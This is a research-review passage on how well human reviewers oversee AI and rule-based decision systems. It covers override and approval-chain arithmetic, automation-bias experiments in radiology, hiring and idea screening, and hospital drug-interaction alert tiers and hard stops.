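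The two errors are usually not equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are refusals. A wrong refusal leaves a family without income, whereas a wrong payment costs the agency money. If a wrong refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrong payment, review does more good than harm when *eck* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With the rates above, *k* must exceed 1.9. An agency that considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong payment should therefore keep this reviewer, even though she makes its decisions less accurate overall.

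The threat example shows how badly accuracy alone can mislead. A moderator who dismissed all 10,089 flags unread would stop no threats but be right 99.1% of the time. The careful moderator stops 81 threats, yet she is right only 95% of the time.

### Telling errors apart and deciding when to act

A reviewer can perform badly because she cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, or because she is too ready or too reluctant to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, to distinguish these problems. Here the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she detects such outputs, and her response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she sees. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study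 of language models that check recommendations, similarly describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them.

Two rates determine both sensitivity and the criterion. *H* is the share of real signals that the reviewer reports, and *F* is the share of other cases that she reports by mistake. *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]. For the moderator, with real threats as the signal, *H* is 90% and *F* is 5%, so her sensitivity is about 2.9. If she became readier to suspend, she might approve 95% of real flags and 10% of false ones, which would change her criterion but leave her sensitivity the same.

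This matters for chains of approval because people adjust to them. Sah and Stiglitz show that screeners in a hierarchy should be less strict than screeners in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, because someone else will check what they accept. If the moderator and the supervisor both loosen their standards, so that each approves action on 95% of real threats and 10% of harmless cases, they act on 81 threats and wrongly suspend 100 users. The moderator working alone acts on the same number of threats but wrongly suspends five times as many users.

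Now suppose both moderators skim because each knows the other is checking. They still approve 90% of real flags, but now approve 22% of false ones. Together they act on 73 threats and wrongly suspend 484 users, so the platform catches fewer threats than the careful moderator did alone and wrongly suspends almost as many users. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing, and trials with paired reviewers have measured it.

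The argument for requiring both people's consent is also weaker when they can adjust their strictness. If either person can suspend a user but both become much stricter, approving 69% of real flags and 0.74% of false ones, they act on 81 threats and wrongly suspend just under 150 users. Requiring both consents is still better here, but by much less than in the table. In one case Sah and Stiglitz work out, with equal stakes and screeners who choose the best thresholds, the polyarchy does better when good projects are in the minority. This reverses their result for fixed strictness, so a low base rate alone isn't enough to tell which rule is better.

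*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold for a reviewer's decision from the base rate, the reviewer's sensitivity and how bad each type of error is. Among the flags the moderator reviews, false positives outnumber real threats by 111 to 1. If both errors were equally bad, she should approve a suspension only when what she reads is at least 111 times as likely to come from a real threat as from a false positive. If a missed threat is 50 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, a factor of about two is enough. The odds against an unflagged account being a real threat are almost 99,000 to 1, so she should require much stronger evidence before suspending one.

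*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise finds that the best reviewer uses two thresholds, a lower one when the system raises an alert and a higher one when it is silent. Leaning towards the system is therefore partly rational, and agreement alone does not prove automation bias, which means leaning further than the system's record justifies.

Recommendations can change how much evidence a reviewer requires without her noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those without help, yet overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation required about as much evidence as those without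 help. Participants who knew more about the task distinguished the cases better, but the amount of evidence they required changed just as much. All were lay people solving puzzles, so the result may not carry over to investigators. Still, it shows that an employer who tracks only accuracy could miss a shift from missed cases to false accusations.

The remedy depends on which of the two is the problem. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI stuck to their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. By the formula above, that is a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Telling these people to trust the AI more would make them accept more of its correct answers and more of its errors. They would need better evidence or more skill to accept more correct answers and fewer errors.

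### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer's rates also depend on her job and her workplace. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derive from it the four conditions that the EDPS later took up.

The first is causal power, which means she must be able to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. On the platform, a moderator whose rejections have no effect has a *c* and an *f* of zero, no matter how well she reads.

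She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and what would reduce it. She can be unsure about a lot, as long as she knows enough for the task. If she cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones at all, *c* equals *f*, and her overrides raise accuracy only when the machine is wrong more than half the time.

Self-control means a reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion also weakens self-control, so a moderator's sensitivity at the start of a shift may be a poor predictor of her sensitivity at the end.

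Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk while taking other people's interests into account. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires but use them to reject applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. More ordinary conflicts also count, such as when a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates is reluctant to correct an unfair ranking because that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

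According to Sterz and colleagues, somebody who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is someone who has that responsibility and fitting intentions. This gives a principled reason not to blame a reviewer for an error she couldn't see on her screen. Requiring her to explain her decisions may make her more attentive, but if she has to explain only her overrides, the requirement may deter her from overriding.

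The conditions help a manager find out why a reviewer fails, but they don't predict how many errors she will catch. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" open, because different settings require different amounts. An employer would still have to measure *c* and *f*.

### What such models leave out

All the calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer. In questions of fairness, the right answer is often disputed, and Langer and colleagues say that anyone measuring whether unfairness is detected must first choose a standard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of recruitment software whose provider measures fairness by minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer must use that measure. If she uses a different one, the same override can count as a caught error under one measure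 and a new mistake under the other.

Reviewers also treat cases one at a time. If a classifier starts to misread a new slang word, each false flag may look plausible, and only someone who compares hundreds of them will see the fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports experimental results suggesting that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect. It recommends sharing responsibility with hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once. Having a second physician read the same scan would not replace this monitoring.

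The rates can also change over time. After months of sound recommendations, a reviewer reasonably turns her attention to other work, which research cited by Sterz and colleagues describes as "learned carelessness". The *c* measured in last year's test may then be higher than her actual *c* when the system fails. The people she screens can also change their behavior, for instance by rewording their threats once they learn what gets an account suspended.

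Finally, the arithmetic does not account for delay. It counts 73 threats as stopped when both people approve the suspension, including any that the supervisor reviews only after the attack.

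## Experiments with a single reviewer

In experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, often because they planted the errors. They can therefore measure what share of wrong recommendations a reviewer corrects and what share of correct ones she changes. They can also randomly assign participants to work with or without a recommendation, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the recommendation.

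### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. The pooled results are given in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

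People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). With an effect of that size, the average participant with AI would outperform roughly three quarters of those without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The first result is relevant to a hospital that would otherwise rely on its doctors alone. An agency deciding whether to add human approval to software that could act by itself needs to compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so most of this evidence is about override.

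The averages hide large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Approving or rejecting a flag at an approval level means choosing among fixed options, and organisations often buy software because it outperforms their staff. The table shows losses under both conditions.

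One of the pooled studies used the same design for different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while those judging hotel reviews introduced more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why reviewers help least where the software is strongest.

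In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the numbers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain than it looks because few experimenters tested the AI alone, leaving only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and because the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, newer AI does not seem to have removed this shortfall.

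Combined results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. Because this comparison is across experiments, it cannot establish that dividing the task caused the improvement. It is consistent with the earlier point that a reviewer adds more by gathering new evidence than by rereading the same message.

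### Doctors who receive wrong recommendations

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The last column below is a calculation that applies the reported rates to those 40 mammograms:

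| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall (suggestions alone: 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice the share of errors that the least experienced did, but still missed over half. The two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones.

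*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, tested what happens when an AI system starts out accurate and gets steadily worse. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten.

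Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have changed at least about one in ten of its correct answers. In the other three blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants who answered before seeing its recommendation. All the recommendations in the last block were wrong, and participants still accepted 42% of them.

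Few participants noticed the decline. Only six mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a malfunction could therefore wait a long time, even while the doctors override many of the wrong answers.

### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

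A recommendation can also be accurate but unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals correct such recommendations. The study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had three stages.

First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed addition and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan's proceeds to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

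Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's recommendations and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

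The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, and the generic model led to discrimination against Italians.

But the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and those with a model earned no more than those without one. They lost much of the benefit of the models' accuracy, and the bias still affected their choices. An auditor who saw only their override rate would probably have thought they were unusually independent.

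Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, and conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The experiment supports only part of this explanation. Professionals' preferences did affect their choices, but no more strongly with a model than without one.

The finding that professionals put their company's interests before fairness rests on much less evidence than the others. It comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but the finding suggests that managers who want reviewers to correct discrimination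 have to tell them so.

The pay in the experiment may have had a similar effect to a company norm, since it rewarded good predictions but not fairness. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) varied this incentive in a lending experiment. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were presented as purely financial. Some participants evidently preferred not to know about discrimination they might feel obliged to correct.

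The Centre's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That seems right for reviewers who are paid by results and never learn how their decisions turned out. The experiment doesn't show how they would behave if their employer also measured and rewarded fairness.

### How far laboratory results carry over to work

These experiments are good evidence that recommendations change people's judgments. The professionals who saw the generic model differed from the others only by chance, so the model must have caused their preference for men. The experiments show less clearly how many errors a reviewer would catch in her real job.

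The software in these experiments was wrong far more often than most software in use. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the heart-sound trial, half of all recommendations were. The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of the errors and changed 17.7% of the correct ratings. At those rates, by the override inequality in the previous section, their review raises accuracy only if the suggestions are wrong more than about 28% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they would lower its accuracy from 95% to about 80%.

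The rates would change. Radiologists would probably reject fewer suggestions from a tool that had worked well for them but also catch fewer of its errors. An experiment with 40 cases can hardly reproduce a job in which a reviewer sees one wrong recommendation a week.

These experiments also don't capture the effects of long use. The heart-sound participants saw ten answers, most of them correct, before the AI began to fail, whereas a hospital's doctors might have used it for a year. Long use could make doctors more trusting and weaken their skills, as the heart-sound trial's researchers warn. It could also teach them where the tool tends to go wrong, if they find out how their patients turned out.

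The stakes are also lower in experiments. A participant who makes a mistake may lose a small bonus, but a doctor can harm a patient and face a lawsuit. That risk may make her read more carefully. It may also make her follow the software, because an error made by following it is easier to defend than one made by overriding it. Laboratory studies cannot settle which effect is stronger, and that probably depends on how her employer treats the two kinds of error.

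### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The EDPS recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's output. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

The heart-sound trial tested this remedy on half of its participants, who classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. They could then revise their own answer. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

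The participants who judged first were about as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the start, which suggests their listening had not got worse. But they then replaced some of their correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy made participants doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

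The gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the last block had only ten recordings. The result is also harder to interpret because, in that block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different sound as a further sign of malfunction. But the trial casts doubt on the idea that a reviewer who has formed her own view will stick to it.

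The two findings may be compatible. Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations. A reviewer who holds on to her first answer accepts fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. Whether her accuracy improves depends on how good her first answers are.

Who makes the final decision may also matter more than the order of the steps. In the heart-sound trial, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's moments later, and could then change their own. In the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, the first reviewer cannot change her answer, and a second person settles any disagreement. An organisation that can pay for a second person would at least avoid the step at which the trial's participants gave up correct answers.

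Even if recording a first judgment does nothing for accuracy, it shows the employer how good reviewers are without the software, and whether they change their answers for better or worse after seeing its output. It also adds time to every case.

### Written explanations

Designers often add explanations so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2025) tested whether this works with 228 people, who screened 48 real submissions to a competition for ideas in global health. Seventy-two were experts connected with MIT Solve, which runs the competition, and the others were students or recent graduates. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each submission.

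Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with a written rationale. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per submission. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's, including when they couldn't see its recommendation:

| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | With rationale |
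|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject, on factual criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject, on criteria of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of the AI's influence on screeners. Adding a rationale increased agreement by about 12 percentage points, but only where the AI rejected a submission on a matter of opinion. In these cases, screeners had the least to check the AI's text against and had disagreed with it most. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

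More agreement with the AI could have improved the screeners' choices if the AI had been right. Lane and colleagues compared those choices with quality ratings by outside judges, and found that screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better submissions than those who had no AI or who also saw rationales. A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than screeners without AI, but that rationales brought no further gain. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) says a newer version adds that rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than those without AI, but none reports that rationales improved on the recommendation alone.

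The AI's recommendations also moved the screeners towards its stricter standard. They passed 68% of submissions without AI, 62% with a bare recommendation and 57% with a rationale, while the AI passed 42%. To limit the number of finalists, the researchers had set the AI's threshold to reject more than half of all entries, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. As in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a recommendation can change how much evidence people require.

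GPT-4's rationales did not reveal how it had reached a recommendation. A language model generates both a recommendation and its rationale by predicting text, so the rationale can be fluent even when the recommendation is unsound. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that written explanations, however persuasive, made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change people's accuracy. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations did harm.

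Pooled results are less clear. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, but their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Harvard result. If the AI is more accurate than the people, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at finding its errors. The 2026 comparison is also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, whereas Lane and colleagues randomly assigned whether reviewers saw a rationale.

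Showing reviewers uncertain recommendations may be a mistake. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which AI advice made people more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Participants treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence, although it overlapped with what they already knew. A designer could hide the recommendation when the AI is uncertain and let the reviewer judge alone. This would need its own test, since reviewers may learn to infer something from a missing recommendation.

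### Training on known errors

Lane and colleagues recommend training reviewers to question AI rationales. Their main evidence is that screeners who clicked more while reading a submission were more likely to override the AI when it gave a rationale for rejecting the submission on factual criteria. But these screeners may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the AI, and the experiment did not test any such training.

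The mammography study is indirect evidence that practice cases matter. Its first ten suggestions were all correct and served to build the radiologists' trust. Practice cases in which some suggestions are wrong, and reviewers learn the right answer each time, might lower trust instead. They would also provide the feedback that the hiring and lending professionals asked for.

A proper test would train half of a group this way and then give everyone new cases with errors of a different kind. The researchers should count corrected errors and wrongly changed answers separately, because training that consists mostly of wrong recommendations could make people suspicious of all recommendations. Green's survey found that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, so employers have some reason to offer training, but not to rely on it as the main safeguard.

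### Overrides and acceptance

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The right to override an algorithm may have the same effect. If the algorithm is better than the people using it, that right could improve decisions even if none of their overrides were improvements, because fewer people would refuse to use the algorithm.

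Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how much letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations increases its use and reduces accuracy. In an online prediction task, 292 people chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points.

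Sele and Chugunova found that participants' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, where they could have helped most.

Whether allowing overrides improves overall accuracy depends on how accurate people are when they refuse the algorithm. Suppose 66 of 100 loan officers would use an algorithm that they cannot override, and 73 would use it if they could. The algorithm is right 90% of the time, and officers who refuse it are right 75% of the time. Allowing overrides raises the accuracy of the seven additional users by 15 percentage points each, but it also lets all 73 make harmful changes. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if overriding lowers the 73 users' accuracy by less than about 1.4 points on average. If officers who refuse the algorithm are right only 50% of the time, this limit rises to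 about 3.8 points.

The designer can limit the damage from a careless override by capping the adjustment, for instance by letting a loan officer move a score by only a few points. Dietvorst and colleagues' evidence suggests that people may still be willing to use the algorithm under such a cap. But the cap also prevents the reviewer from correcting a serious error, so it suits routine forecasts better than decisions such as suspending an account or refusing a benefit. Sele and Chugunova say that the balance depends on the setting, including how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and process the information behind the recommendation.

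If an employer requires staff to use the software, greater willingness to use it matters less, though reluctant staff can still find ways around it. Judging an override by how well people like it is also risky, because a button can make loan officers comfortable with an algorithm without correcting a single error. Green's objection that a human reviewer legitimises bad systems then applies to the button as well. An organisation that introduces an override to win acceptance should therefore say so, and should not list it as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors people catch with it.

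## Trials of alert tiers, second reviewers and hard stops

Hospitals have tested override rules and second reviews for longer than most organisations. Their prescribing software has warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades, and it logs how each doctor responds. Most of this software is rule-based, meaning it checks each prescription against a list of risky combinations and doses rather than using machine learning. A doctor accepts an alert by changing the prescription and overrides it by prescribing the drug anyway.

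### Grading drug alerts by severity

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared alert logs from two academic hospitals for the year starting in February 2004. Both hospitals used the same rule-based service to check for drug interactions. One graded the alerts by severity, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other showed them all the same way.

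| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the year | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't show whether doctors paid attention to the alerts, because a hard stop leaves them no choice. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for tiers, because doctors could override them at both hospitals and accepted them almost three times as often where alerts were graded. But the two hospitals may have differed in their doctors and patients, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that the accepted alerts were right.

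An earlier report on the same system, Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, describes how the tiers worked in 31 primary care practices around Boston:

- Level 1, 0.4% of alerts: the doctor has to remove one of the two drugs before continuing.
- Level 2, 22.7%: she may keep both drugs but has to give a reason.
- Level 3, 76.9%: the warning appears on the screen and requires no response.

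More than three quarters of the alerts therefore did not interrupt anyone. Doctors accepted 46% of the level 2 alerts, but the rate varied widely by drug combination. They accepted 63% of alerts about a muscle relaxant combined with the painkiller tramadol, and only 28% of alerts about dexamethasone combined with aprepitant. Cancer doctors often prescribe those two together to prevent nausea during chemotherapy, and a severity grade does not account for the reason for a prescription.

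A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat patients uses a newer rule-based system with a similar ladder. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that it flagged in 2024:

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
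| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

These shares mostly reflect what each level allows. The hospital's reminders hardly ever stop a prescription, but turning them into warnings wouldn't necessarily stop 54% of those cases, because the levels may also have covered different kinds of mistake.

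The flagging rules strongly affected how many prescriptions were stopped. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists revised the dose limits for a nasal spray prescribed to children. Flags for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and the share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital did not issue rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. By December that share had fallen to 33%, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Over the year, the spray accounted for 37% of all stopped prescriptions. An auditor who followed only the monthly rate would have mistaken the effect of the rule change for a sudden increase in doctors' caution.

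### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so the average override rate is very weak evidence of whether patients were safe.

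The peer-reviewed evidence varies just as widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which pharmacists, doctors or nurses had usually judged the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The judges classed 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides as appropriate, but 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides. Where researchers compared the judges within a study, they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the spread is more likely to come from different alerts and different standards than from careless judging.

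The doctors' own reasons don't help much. The two most common were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either can be a good reason, but a busy doctor would also pick it to close the alert window.

Doctors override many alerts largely because few of them require action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode even 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that its system labelled very severe between 2019 and 2021. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of all the alerts. The system also compared prescriptions over too long a period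 and did not account for test results that would have ruled out a danger.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' outcomes also reported an improvement. If a doctor rightly overrides 80 alerts out of 100 and changes 20 dangerous prescriptions, the alerts are worthwhile. But she may stop distinguishing the alerts she should act on from those she can safely override. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

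Fewer and better-targeted alerts seem to help. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), the software warned about certain painkillers only if a genetic test had shown that the patient breaks them down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), but only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The study did not randomise these alerts against broader ones. The novelty of a genetic warning may also have raised the acceptance rate, though the rate stayed at 60% or above in every year from 2020 to 2024.

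### A trial that removed the override

If doctors override alerts too often, a hospital can remove that option. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. The alert, again rule-based, concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause serious bleeding. They assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the hospitals' standard practice or a "nearly" hard stop. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, clinicians who met the nearly hard stop had to telephone the pharmacy to continue prescribing.

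Clinicians in the group with the block responded as intended to 57.2% of alerts, meaning that they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months, according to Penn Medicine, because four patients in the group with the block had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

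Accounts differ on whether the block harmed patients. According to Penn Medicine's announcement, none of the four patients came to harm. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* Perhaps he counted a delay in urgent treatment as a harm in itself.

The group with the block received 194 alerts, so there were about two delays for every hundred alerts. The block led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, or 21 for each delay. It did more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have injured a patient as badly as a delay did. The trial was too small and too short to determine whether that was the case.

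The trial does show the purpose of an override, which is to let a doctor treat the few patients who need both drugs at once. Blocking the combination may well have been right for most patients, but the rule could not identify these exceptions as a doctor at the bedside could. Judged by how many prescriptions changed, the doctor's override looked like a defect in the system, and its value became clear only when someone followed the patients.

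Clinicians could still get an order through, but they had to phone a pharmacist to override the block instead of doing it themselves. For urgent cases this was evidently too slow or too much trouble, though it is unclear from the published accounts which.

The Boston practices listed the same two drugs at level 2. Doctors could keep both if they gave a reason, and they accepted 45% of the alerts about warfarin with the double-strength tablet of the antibiotic. This is not strictly comparable with the 57% in Philadelphia, because the Boston practices were clinics rather than hospital wards and Paterno counted acceptance differently. Still, it suggests that asking for a reason can achieve much of what a block does while leaving exceptions to the doctor. Boston kept its hard stops for a very small number of life-threatening pairs that doctors should never combine. For anything else, a hard stop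 is safe only if the person who can lift it answers before the patient needs the drug.

### Two people on the same task

Adding a second reviewer is less restrictive than a block and, in theory, also powerful, as the calculation for two independent approvers showed. But social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task, can reduce the gain. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it in a group. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do the same thing. In most approval chains both reviewers do the same thing, and many chains meet all three conditions.

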